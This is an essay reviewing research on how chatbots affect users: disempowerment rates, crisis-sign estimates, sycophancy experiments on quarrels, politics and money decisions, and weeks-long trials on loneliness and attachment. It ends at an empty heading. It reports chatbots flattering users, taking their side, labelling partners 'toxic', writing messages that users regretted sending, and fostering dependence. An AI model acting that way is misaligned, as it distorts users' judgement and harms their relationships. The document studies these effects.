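Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious problems in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or with regrets about something they did on Claude's advice. A classifier rated the potential for each type from none to severe. It found severe potential for false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild potential was far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type.

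The rate was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 9.5%, and near zero in those about software development. Claude sometimes labelled a partner "toxic" or wrote a complete message for the user to send. Some users reported sending such a message and then wrote things like "I regretted it instantly". But the classifier mostly measured the risk of harm, not confirmed cases of it.

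Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that the user had acted on a distorted value judgement or on a script Claude had written. But users who had apparently acted on a false belief still rated the conversation favourably.

Anthropic also found that moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users rated. It could not tell why, but Claude's users may have changed, or they may have begun to rate different kinds of conversation.

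### How many people show signs of crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency or emotional reliance. The table gives the figures from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
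| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit as well as explicit signs of suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, according to The Decoder, and 0.15% of that is about 1.2 million people a week whose conversations included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Adding the three groups would overstate the total, since some people belong to more than one.

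These estimates are uncertain because detecting anything so rare is difficult. Suppose 100 people in 100,000 are planning suicide, and a classifier identifies 80 of them. If it also wrongly flags just 0.1% of everyone else, that adds about 100 people. The company would then report 180 people, or 0.18%, although the true rate was 0.10% and most of those flagged were not planning suicide. A classifier that missed more people could make the estimate too low. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

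The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since some of the 1.2 million may have opened it because they were already in crisis. Even so, rare mistakes matter when so many people are involved. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of them, that would be 12,000 people in a week.

### The heaviest users

Phang and colleagues classed people as heavy users if they ranked among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, by number of messages, on at least one day. The researchers then kept only those who held more than 80% of their conversations in English, which left about 6,000 people.

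Even in this group, emotional use was very uneven. Most people triggered a typical classifier in very few of their conversations, often less than 1%. In the top tenth of users the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

A survey of 4,076 users, 1,743 of them heavy users, is consistent with these findings. Heavy users were only slightly more likely than a random sample of voice users to consider ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups did not. Heavy users were also slightly more likely to be upset by a change in its voice or personality. The researchers could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed more affection and sought more support in their conversations, which suggests that the classifiers were detecting something real.

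The researchers also followed heavy users for up to three months. Among those with at least 14 days of use, emotional cues mostly stayed level or declined, but they increased in a small minority. The records can't show whether ChatGPT's replies or something else, such as a bereavement, caused the increase. The study could also have missed people who confide only by typing, because it selected heavy users by their voice messages.

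Anthropic identified its most dependent users from what they wrote. Severe attachment appeared in about 1 in 1,200 conversations and severe reliance in 1 in 2,500. The Decoder describes the reliant users as compulsively consulting Claude about health, law, parenting, work and relationships, over 40 to more than 300 exchanges. One asked, "should I shower or eat first?" These users became distressed when they hit message limits or lost conversations.

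Neither company's study fully shows who these people are. OpenAI did not collect some basic facts about ChatGPT users, such as gender, and Anthropic's study examined conversations without following individuals over time. Researchers can ask about age and loneliness in surveys, but they may reach very few people who use a chatbot this intensively. A sample of 2,000 users would include about three people from a group that makes up 0.15% of users.

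### Benefits that users report

Many users say that chatbots help them. In the survey by Phang and colleagues, both heavy users and randomly sampled users tended to say that ChatGPT helped them cope with difficult situations. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which people often rated AI's emotional replies as more supportive than human ones. Young people in the Jed Foundation's research had mixed reactions.

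In a 2025 study, Anthropic compared the tone of people's first three messages with that of their last three, and found that conversations about advice, coaching, counselling and companionship ended slightly more positively than they began. This is some evidence that people's mood doesn't steadily worsen during a conversation. But people often start by describing what is wrong and then discuss what to do about it, which would make their later messages sound more positive even if the people themselves felt no better. Anthropic also didn't check how people felt the next day.

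The most striking reports of benefit come from a 2024 paper by Maples and colleagues, who surveyed students using Replika when it ran on GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. Some students said the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. These reports should be taken seriously because the students knew their own situation better than any classifier could. But suicidal thoughts often come and go, and the survey had no comparison group to show how many students would have recovered without the app. The survey also couldn't include anyone who had died, and it may have missed people who had stopped using Replika because it hadn't helped them.

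### Who can check the figures

Outside researchers can rarely check what companies report about their users. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," says Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, in Guo's article *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which combines seven existing collections of conversations that users agreed to share. The combined set has 24,521 conversations from 5,000 people between 2023 and 2025, far fewer than the companies have.

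WildChat, a larger public collection, contains more than a million conversations from its first year. Researchers offered free access to chatbots on a public website, and users agreed that their conversations might be published. People who accept those terms may hold back their most private troubles, or may use the site for requests that other services refuse. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) uses WildChat to study behaviour, particularly erotic conversations, that it argues companies leave out of their reports. Anthropic's 2025 study did report that romantic and sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1% of conversations, but it excluded roleplay from the rest of its analysis.

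In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude conversations. According to Anthropic (2026), the groups saw only categories and percentages, not the conversations themselves, and could publish findings that embarrassed the company. A badly worded question could sort conversations into misleading categories, and nobody could read the conversations to find the mistake. Anthropic withheld all the results for one question from a group at Oxford because it suspected this had happened.

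Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask a classifier to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however trivial, and ordinary conversations will look harmful. The disempowerment study avoided this error by allowing the classifier to answer "none".

Researchers have even less data on companion apps, where emotional use is presumably most common. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) relies on 553 transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI. The researchers kept 145 after removing very short conversations and roleplay unconnected to the user's real identity. The 47 Replika transcripts averaged 564 turns, mainly because a few were extremely long. Because users chose which conversations to donate, the collection can show how these apps respond to some people in distress, but not how many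 of their users are distressed.

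## Experiments on advice: what flattery does to judgement

Conversation records show that chatbots sometimes take the user's side in a quarrel, but not whether the user would have behaved better after a different answer. To find out, researchers have to give different answers to similar people. Cheng and colleagues did this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Those who received a flattering reply felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends than those who received a critical one. But everyone in these experiments received some advice. Other trials, which included people who received no advice or talked about something else, suggest that ordinary chatbots distort judgement less than many researchers expected.

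### Three experiments on quarrels

For the first two experiments, Cheng and colleagues adapted written dilemmas from four Reddit posts on subjects such as extended family and household responsibilities. The Reddit community had judged each poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read one dilemma, imagined having written it, and then read either a flattering or a critical reply. According to the preprint, the flattering replies were GPT-4o's own answers to the posts. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite those answers to follow the arguments of the human verdict, and used the results as the critical replies.

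Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. These three ratings measured their willingness to repair the relationship. The first experiment, with 804 people, also varied the tone of the reply. In the second, with 801, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, although AI had written every reply.

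In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. To find them, the researchers screened 1,713 people for a past conflict very similar to one of four situations, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. According to Cheng and colleagues, the model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

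The table shows how the flattered group differed from the criticised group, in points on the seven-point scales. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Written dilemma, tone varied | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39), or 62% | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03), or 28% |
| Written dilemma, label varied | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88), or 43% | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71), or 21% |
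| Live chat about a real quarrel | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26), or 25% | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22), or 10% |

The percentages are relative to the criticised group's average, so they depend on where the scale starts. If the same answers were scored from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the 62% would become about 89%. The differences in points would not change, so they are a better guide.

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which most resembles ordinary use. People know far more about their own quarrels than about a story they have just read, so a chatbot's opinion probably sways them less. The published figures imply that even the flattered group's average willingness to make amends was about 4.4, slightly above the middle of the scale.

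The messages to the other person show the same pattern as the ratings. After a critical reply, 75% of writers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one. Writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than rating how willing one is to apologise, although it is easy when nobody will receive it. Flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the effect.

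### Trust, tone and labels

Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also said they were more likely to use the same adviser again, by 0.61 points in the live chat and by 0.83 and 0.96 points in the written experiments. In the live chat, they had more trust in the flattering chatbot's competence (by 0.43 points) and integrity (by 0.45 points).

Neither a machine-like tone nor an AI label significantly weakened the effect of flattery on people's judgement. People rated the same replies as better and more trustworthy when they believed a person had written them, with a difference of 1.09 points for moral trust, but replies they believed came from an AI swayed them about as much. A small protective effect could have gone undetected, but reminding users that they are talking to a machine seems unlikely to solve the problem.

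Flattery had a larger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. Cheng and colleagues conclude that this perception makes sycophancy more harmful. But the researchers measured this perception and did not assign it at random, so participants may instead have considered the adviser objective because they found its reply convincing.

### Did flattery raise confidence, or did criticism lower it?

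Suppose the woman who consults a chatbot about her partner would rate herself 5 out of 7 for being in the right before she asks. If flattery leaves her at 5 and criticism lowers her to 4, an experiment comparing the two will show a one-point difference. It will show the same difference if she starts at 4, criticism leaves her there and flattery raises her to 5. In the first case, the flattering chatbot failed to help her see her mistake but didn't make her more self-righteous.

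The three experiments can't distinguish these cases. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. The flattered groups' average self-ratings, calculated from the published differences and percentages, were 5.1 to 5.3 across the three experiments, while the criticised groups' averages ranged from about 3.3 to 4.2. We would expect this pattern if people usually start out fairly sure of themselves and criticism causes most of the difference between the groups. But the experiments used different quarrels, so the starting points may have differed too.

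*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, co-written by Cheng, provides more direct evidence. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a flattering chatbot or a neutral one. After a single conversation, the flattered group blamed the other person no more than the neutral group did, and was no less willing to take that person's perspective. Blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right, and the neutral chatbot may have seemed mildly approving. Even so, the result makes it harder to attribute all of the earlier difference to flattery.

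Another weakness of the live chat is that the critical chatbot was told to condemn every user, whatever they had done, even though the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants were presumably in the right, or mostly so. The critical chatbot misled those participants, and a greater willingness to apologise was not an improvement for them. It is also unsurprising that people preferred a chatbot that approved of them to one that called their behaviour morally unacceptable.

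The written dilemmas avoid part of this problem because Reddit users had already judged the posters to be at fault. But the researchers picked posts on which GPT-4o had disagreed with that verdict, so the results show what can happen when a chatbot sides with someone most people would blame, rather than the average effect of asking a chatbot about a quarrel. That average also depends on how often chatbots side with users in such cases and how often users are at fault.

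### The exchange in *Science*

In July 2026 *Science*, which had published the experiments, printed a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but raises questions about their method and interpretation. According to *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), a Simanaitis Says blog post that quotes from the exchange, Meng's main objection is that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not represent how people talk to those they know, since people flatter each other too. Meng also warns that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

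The objection mainly concerns the audit of 11 models, but it also affects how to interpret the experiments. Consulting the chatbot instead of her sister did little damage if the sister would have taken the woman's side just as readily, but the chatbot did more damage if it replaced a blunt friend.

In their reply, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human comparison is ideal, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose judges with no stake in the quarrel because many users expect a chatbot to be impartial. They add that it is still unknown whether friends would differ from chatbots more or less than strangers do. Their defence is reasonable for users who want an outside opinion, but weaker for those who only want sympathy after a bad day.

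### Political opinions and overconfidence

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 participants. In the first, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their views, some with one that questioned them, and some with GPT-4o without special instructions. A comparison group talked about cats and dogs, so that the researchers could test separately whether flattery raises certainty and whether disagreement lowers it.

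Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than in the comparison group, while the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. Validation also raised certainty by 4.04 points. If quarrels work the same way, flattery and criticism may each account for part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found. The changes were small, though, and people's views on gun control are usually older and firmer than their views on a recent quarrel.

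Rathje and colleagues expected GPT-4o without special instructions to make people's attitudes more extreme, but they found no significant increase. Although it may still have affected the people who used it, a chatbot told to flatter is a poor guide to what an ordinary one does.

The validating chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants considered these chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, which would make this overconfidence hard for users to correct.

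The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated validation from information. Some chatbots supplied facts for or against the user's view, while others agreed or disagreed without facts. Flattering and disagreeable chatbots had different effects on how extreme users' views were only when they supplied facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that tone mattered little. A chatbot can apparently mislead people more effectively by presenting only one side of the evidence than by praising them.

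### Decisions with money at stake

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared ordinary chatbots with no chatbot. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, most with real money at stake. Participants decided, for example, how much of $3 to give a stranger, or how to divide savings between a safe account and shares. They first said which way they were leaning, then had either no conversation, a conversation of up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or one with a chatbot told to help them feel confident in their leaning. They then made their final choice.

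The ordinary chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices with the chatbot than without one. Their choices differed by an average of 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot, and the gap was 0.22 smaller, or about a fifth, with one. If users had taken the chatbot's considerations at face value, the gap should have widened.

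The more sycophantic chatbot, which gave 77% supporting considerations, removed most of this effect, leaving people about as far apart as they would have been without any conversation. The extra flattery therefore influenced decisions, but not enough to make them more extreme than those people made alone. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

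Conlon and Schwardmann think users learn something from the chatbot and allow for its bias. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so at least some of the movement was towards better decisions. On matters of taste or values, moving closer to people who lean the other way may not be an improvement. The conversations also made participants more confident that they had chosen well. As in the political experiments, content mattered more than manner. The share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did.

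These results may not apply to quarrels. Some of the decisions involved fairness or generosity, and the chatbot made people's choices more alike in those too, but none required people to admit that they had hurt someone they knew. The chatbot also had a full description of each problem, whereas in a quarrel it has only the user's account and so may have no opposing facts to offer.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule, giving them feedback that tended either to confirm their guesses or to expose mistakes. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the experiment as evidence that AI may heighten confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. A chatbot might therefore improve a decision by bringing new facts to it, but make it worse if it only supplies more examples of what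 the user expected.

The studies seem to disagree about whether people like flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot very slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In the research on human interaction, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, rather than that its advice was the most useful. These findings are compatible if people want more validation than a neutral chatbot gives but no more than ordinary chatbots provide. Companies would then have little reason to make their products either more or less sycophantic.

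### Do people follow the advice, and does it help?

Greater self-confidence matters more if it leads people to act. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, tested whether people act on a chatbot's personal advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a comparison group discussed hobbies and interests.

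Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot also made suggestions. The difference of 16 percentage points is a fairer measure of the effect than the 75.6% alone. Both figures are self-reported, and some participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

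People didn't seem much more careful when more was at stake. Over 60% reported following advice that an automatic grader had rated as high-stakes, and 62% did so even when their problem was among the most severe. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice only from 73.6% to 77.7%, but a chatbot with a memory could collect far more details over months.

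The advice brought no measurable lasting benefit compared with talking about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal matter felt slightly worse than the hobby group, perhaps because they had just been thinking about their problems. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. People who were ready to change something may have been more likely both to act and to feel better. Since everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, it can't show whether using one is better than not using one.

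The trial did not find more harm either. In every group, about 6 to 8% of people got noticeably worse on short questionnaires for depression or anxiety, whatever they had discussed. But the researchers had added a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. It caught 0.09% of the chatbot's messages, and 22 participants would otherwise have seen at least one such reply. Commercial chatbots may lack such a filter, and the trial did not recruit people who were ill or in crisis, so it can't rule out dangerous medical advice like that described in case reports.

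Luettgau and colleagues didn't vary how much the chatbot flattered people. Their overall measure of sycophancy was unrelated to whether users followed the advice. When they later examined its components separately, users who had received more flattery were more likely to follow the advice. This evidence is weak because the researchers hadn't planned the analysis and users' behaviour may have prompted the flattery.

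### Repeated advice

A person who confides in a chatbot most nights might be affected in ways that a single conversation wouldn't show. A three-week trial of 1,364 people in early 2026 tested for such effects. Participants either had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot or were given no chatbot. The researchers chose topics on which flattery would be risky, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

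People with the flattering chatbot felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one. Their certainty didn't grow over the three weeks. They were also no less intellectually humble (willing to accept that they might be wrong) than the neutral group.

Participants did say they were more likely to act on the flattering chatbot's advice, which was also more self-focused and less considerate of others. They said they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with other people. The researchers suggest that feeling easily understood by the chatbot made friends and family seem less satisfying by comparison. Flattery might therefore harm a user's relationships even if it doesn't change the user's opinion of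 who was right in a quarrel.

Hardly any of these studies observed how people treated someone they knew. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded real choices, but the other people affected were strangers. A better test would recruit people in the middle of a quarrel, randomly give some of them an ordinary chatbot and others none, and later ask the other person in each quarrel whether they received an apology.

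## Trials lasting weeks: loneliness, attachment and dependence

People tend to feel a little less lonely just after talking to a companion chatbot. Trials lasting one to six weeks have mostly found that this relief doesn't build up. Whether chatbots seem to help also depends a good deal on what researchers compare them with. Participants grew somewhat attached to relationship-seeking chatbots, but they typically used the chatbots for only 5 to 15 minutes a day, so these trials can't show what happens to people who use them for hours a day.

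### Relief after a conversation

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes talking to a companion chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among those who talked to the chatbot and by 7.1 among those who talked to a person, but rose by 4.9 among those who did nothing. The human partner was a stranger typing in the same chat window, so the study didn't compare the chatbot with a friend.

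The comparison with YouTube is less clear. Loneliness fell by 3.1 points among the 37 people who watched videos. The drop was not statistically significant, but with so few people the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The groups were small partly because the researchers excluded about half of their recruits for failing a comprehension check. Including them gave similar results.

A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, tested which features of a chatbot matter. Everyone talked to GPT-4, but each group's version had different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a conversation with a caring companion and by 2.1 points after one with an assistant that offered no emotional responses. Loneliness didn't change significantly when the chatbot would help only with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. The companion scored 71 out of 100 for making people feel heard, compared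 with 25 for the assistant. But the assistant's instructions made it colder than ChatGPT or Claude usually is, so the difference between companion apps and general assistants is probably smaller.

De Freitas and colleagues think that feeling heard explains most of the relief, and their statistical analysis supports this. But participants rated how heard they felt at the same time as their loneliness, so some may have judged the chatbot more kindly because they already felt better.

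To find out whether the relief lasts, the researchers had 314 people talk to the companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. In the chatbot group, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 afterwards, a drop of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Loneliness also declined over the week in both groups, perhaps because the daily questions felt like a sign of care. If the benefits were accumulating, the difference between the groups should have grown from day to day, but it didn't.

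The journal version of the paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes "momentary reductions in loneliness". In his later review, De Freitas calls the relief acute rather than durable. Feeling less lonely for an evening may still be worthwhile, even if the loneliness returns the next day.

### What the MIT and OpenAI trial randomised

The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues had nine groups, one for each combination of mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice). The researchers asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

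The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users who chatted for the same amount of time. The revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned modes or topics on any of the four outcomes. The original comparison was risky because voice made people chat for longer, so someone who typed for eight minutes a day was unusually keen, while someone who spoke for eight minutes was closer to typical. Matching users by chat time therefore loses much of the protection that randomisation provides.

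The assigned modes did change the conversations. An automatic classifier found empathetic responses in 47% of the chatbot's text messages and 29% of its messages in the neutral voice. In 14% of its messages in the expressive voice, the chatbot disregarded signs that the user was uncomfortable or wanted space, compared with 3% in text. These differences apparently weren't large enough to change how lonely or dependent people were after a month.

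People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent and with more problematic use, and they socialised less. These associations were small. A person whose daily time with the chatbot was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.03 points higher on the four-point loneliness scale and 0.10 points higher on the five-point dependence scale. The difference in dependence is about a seventh of a standard deviation.

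Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's earlier scores, so the link between loneliness and chatting isn't simply due to lonely people chatting more from the start. But a setback partway through the month could have caused both the loneliness and the extra chatting. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

The trial also included few people who resembled heavy users in everyday life. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 completed the study and met its rules, which excluded anyone who missed three days in a row. Most of these participants had never used a companion app. Those who had used one tended to end the trial more dependent on ChatGPT, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

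### Setting the dose of relationship-seeking

Kirk and colleagues randomised the chatbot's behaviour more precisely, using a technique called a steering vector. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers before producing a reply. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add at one of these layers to push the replies in a chosen direction:

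new numbers = old numbers + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how much of the vector the researchers add. At 0 the model behaves as usual. At 0.5 they add half of the vector, and at −1 they subtract all of it.

To find the vector, the researchers used language models to generate thousands of pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. They then used a variant of Direct Preference Optimization to adjust the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the others more likely. The model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, stayed the same. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that adding more of the vector made the model seem warmer and more personal without making it noticeably less coherent.

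Developers can also make a chatbot warmer by instructing it to be, but users can undo this. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner partway through a conversation, instructed models moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point. Participants therefore couldn't easily change the manner of the chatbot they were assigned by asking it to behave differently.

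The vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at a dose of 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but its warmer chatbots were probably still more sycophantic than its colder ones. Some of the effects that Kirk and colleagues attribute to relationship-seeking could therefore come from flattery.

### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

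In the main trial, 1,996 UK adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of five doses, emotional or political topics, and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. About 91% of participants reached the final session. In a separate study, 1,506 people talked to the chatbot once and answered questions again about a month later.

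The table compares the two relationship-seeking doses with the two relationship-avoiding doses, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Average difference | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | No significant change |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Shrank |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Grew |
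| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | No significant change |
| Intention to seek AI company in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end only |

People found the relationship-seeking chatbots less appealing over time and slowly warmed to the others. By the twentieth session, the relationship-seeking chatbots were still more engaging, but by a much smaller margin. This matters for preference training because people usually rate answers after a single short exchange, when relationship-seeking chatbots have their greatest advantage.

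Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI company all peaked at a moderate dose of relationship-seeking (0.5) and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel with robots that look almost human. Because engagement and attachment peaked at the same dose, a company that trained its chatbot on users' ratings might settle near that dose without intending to make anyone attached.

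Commercial models have become more relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues sent 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). The median 2025 model behaved like the steered chatbot at a dose of 0.28. The researchers designed the prompts to test for relationship-seeking, so ordinary conversations may contain less of it. The upward trend is more reliable than the exact level, because every model received the same prompts and had the same grader.

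The growing sadness is harder to interpret. Each Friday, participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". For the first three weeks they knew the conversations would resume on Monday, but in the fourth they were losing access for good. Sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all the groups, mainly because it rose in that final week. A score that stayed level for three weeks and then jumped by 6.4 points would produce the same average trend.

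That pattern could have appeared even if attachment didn't deepen steadily over the month. Some people may also have been sorry to finish the study, which 93% said they had enjoyed. But neither possibility explains why people with relationship-seeking chatbots were sadder on average, since the researchers had assigned the chatbots at random.

At the end of the trial, participants could spend a little more time saying goodbye to the chatbot, for no extra pay. About 44% did, with no significant overall difference between people who had relationship-seeking chatbots and those who had relationship-avoiding ones. The goodbyes are therefore weaker evidence of attachment than the questionnaires. The chatbot's memory also made little difference to most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it.

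### Effects on health

Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health over the month. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection into a score for each. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). In a general population, a month of brief conversations with a warmer chatbot probably has at most a tiny average effect on health compared with a colder one. Relationship-seeking chatbots did improve people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this benefit also shrank over the month.

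The topic of conversation made slightly more difference. Those who discussed their feelings and personal lives ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who debated UK policy. They also relied on the chatbot more, by 8.6 points out of 100, and this difference grew.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that the lower score reflects a missed opportunity rather than direct harm from emotional conversations. Compared with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, those who discussed politics for a month had better emotional health, while those who discussed their feelings were about the same. This explanation is uncertain because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month. But it fits the UK trial of personal advice, in which talking about a problem brought no more lasting benefit than talking about hobbies.

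### Wanting more while liking less

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a pattern researchers have described in addiction. They measured wanting by sadness at the end of each week, and liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. They estimated that wanting and liking both rose in 45.2% of participants and both fell in 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more but wanted it less. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependence.

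They expressed the effect of relationship-seeking as a "number needed to harm", the number of people who would have to be exposed for one extra person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The result was 23, which implies a difference of 1/23, or 4.3 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that the share of people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less rose from roughly 21% to 25%. The number was 11 for people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional conversations, compared with those who had neither, which corresponds to a rise from about 18% to 27%.

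The first estimate is imprecise. Kirk and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look only for an increase, and the result for relationship-seeking had a p-value of 0.025. A conventional two-sided 95% interval would be about zero to nearly 9 percentage points, so the true number needed to harm could be as low as 12 or so high that the effect hardly matters. The combined result is statistically stronger, with a p-value of 0.002.

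Much of the 23% could be noise. The estimate of each person's wanting came from only four weekly answers to one question, and the classification depended on the direction of a trend, however slight. Someone whose liking fell from 80 to 79 while their sadness rose from 10 to 12 could be classified the same way as someone who became miserable without the chatbot. If everyone's trends were random, with rises and falls equally likely, about 25% of people would still show this pattern.

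Wanting rose in about 68% of participants, partly because sadness jumped in the final week, and liking fell in about 41%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of participants would show both by chance (0.68 × 0.41). The actual figure was lower, at 23%, because wanting and liking tended to move together. The 23% therefore shouldn't be read as the proportion of users who were becoming dependent.

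Noise is a poorer explanation for the difference between the groups, because it should affect people with relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots about equally. But a slight shift in many people's ratings could produce that difference even if there were no distinct group of dependent users. Relationship-seeking chatbots began with high ratings that then drifted down, and a small average decline is enough to change some people's ratings from slightly rising to slightly falling. Those people might still like their chatbot more than other participants liked theirs.

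### Word games, diaries and other students

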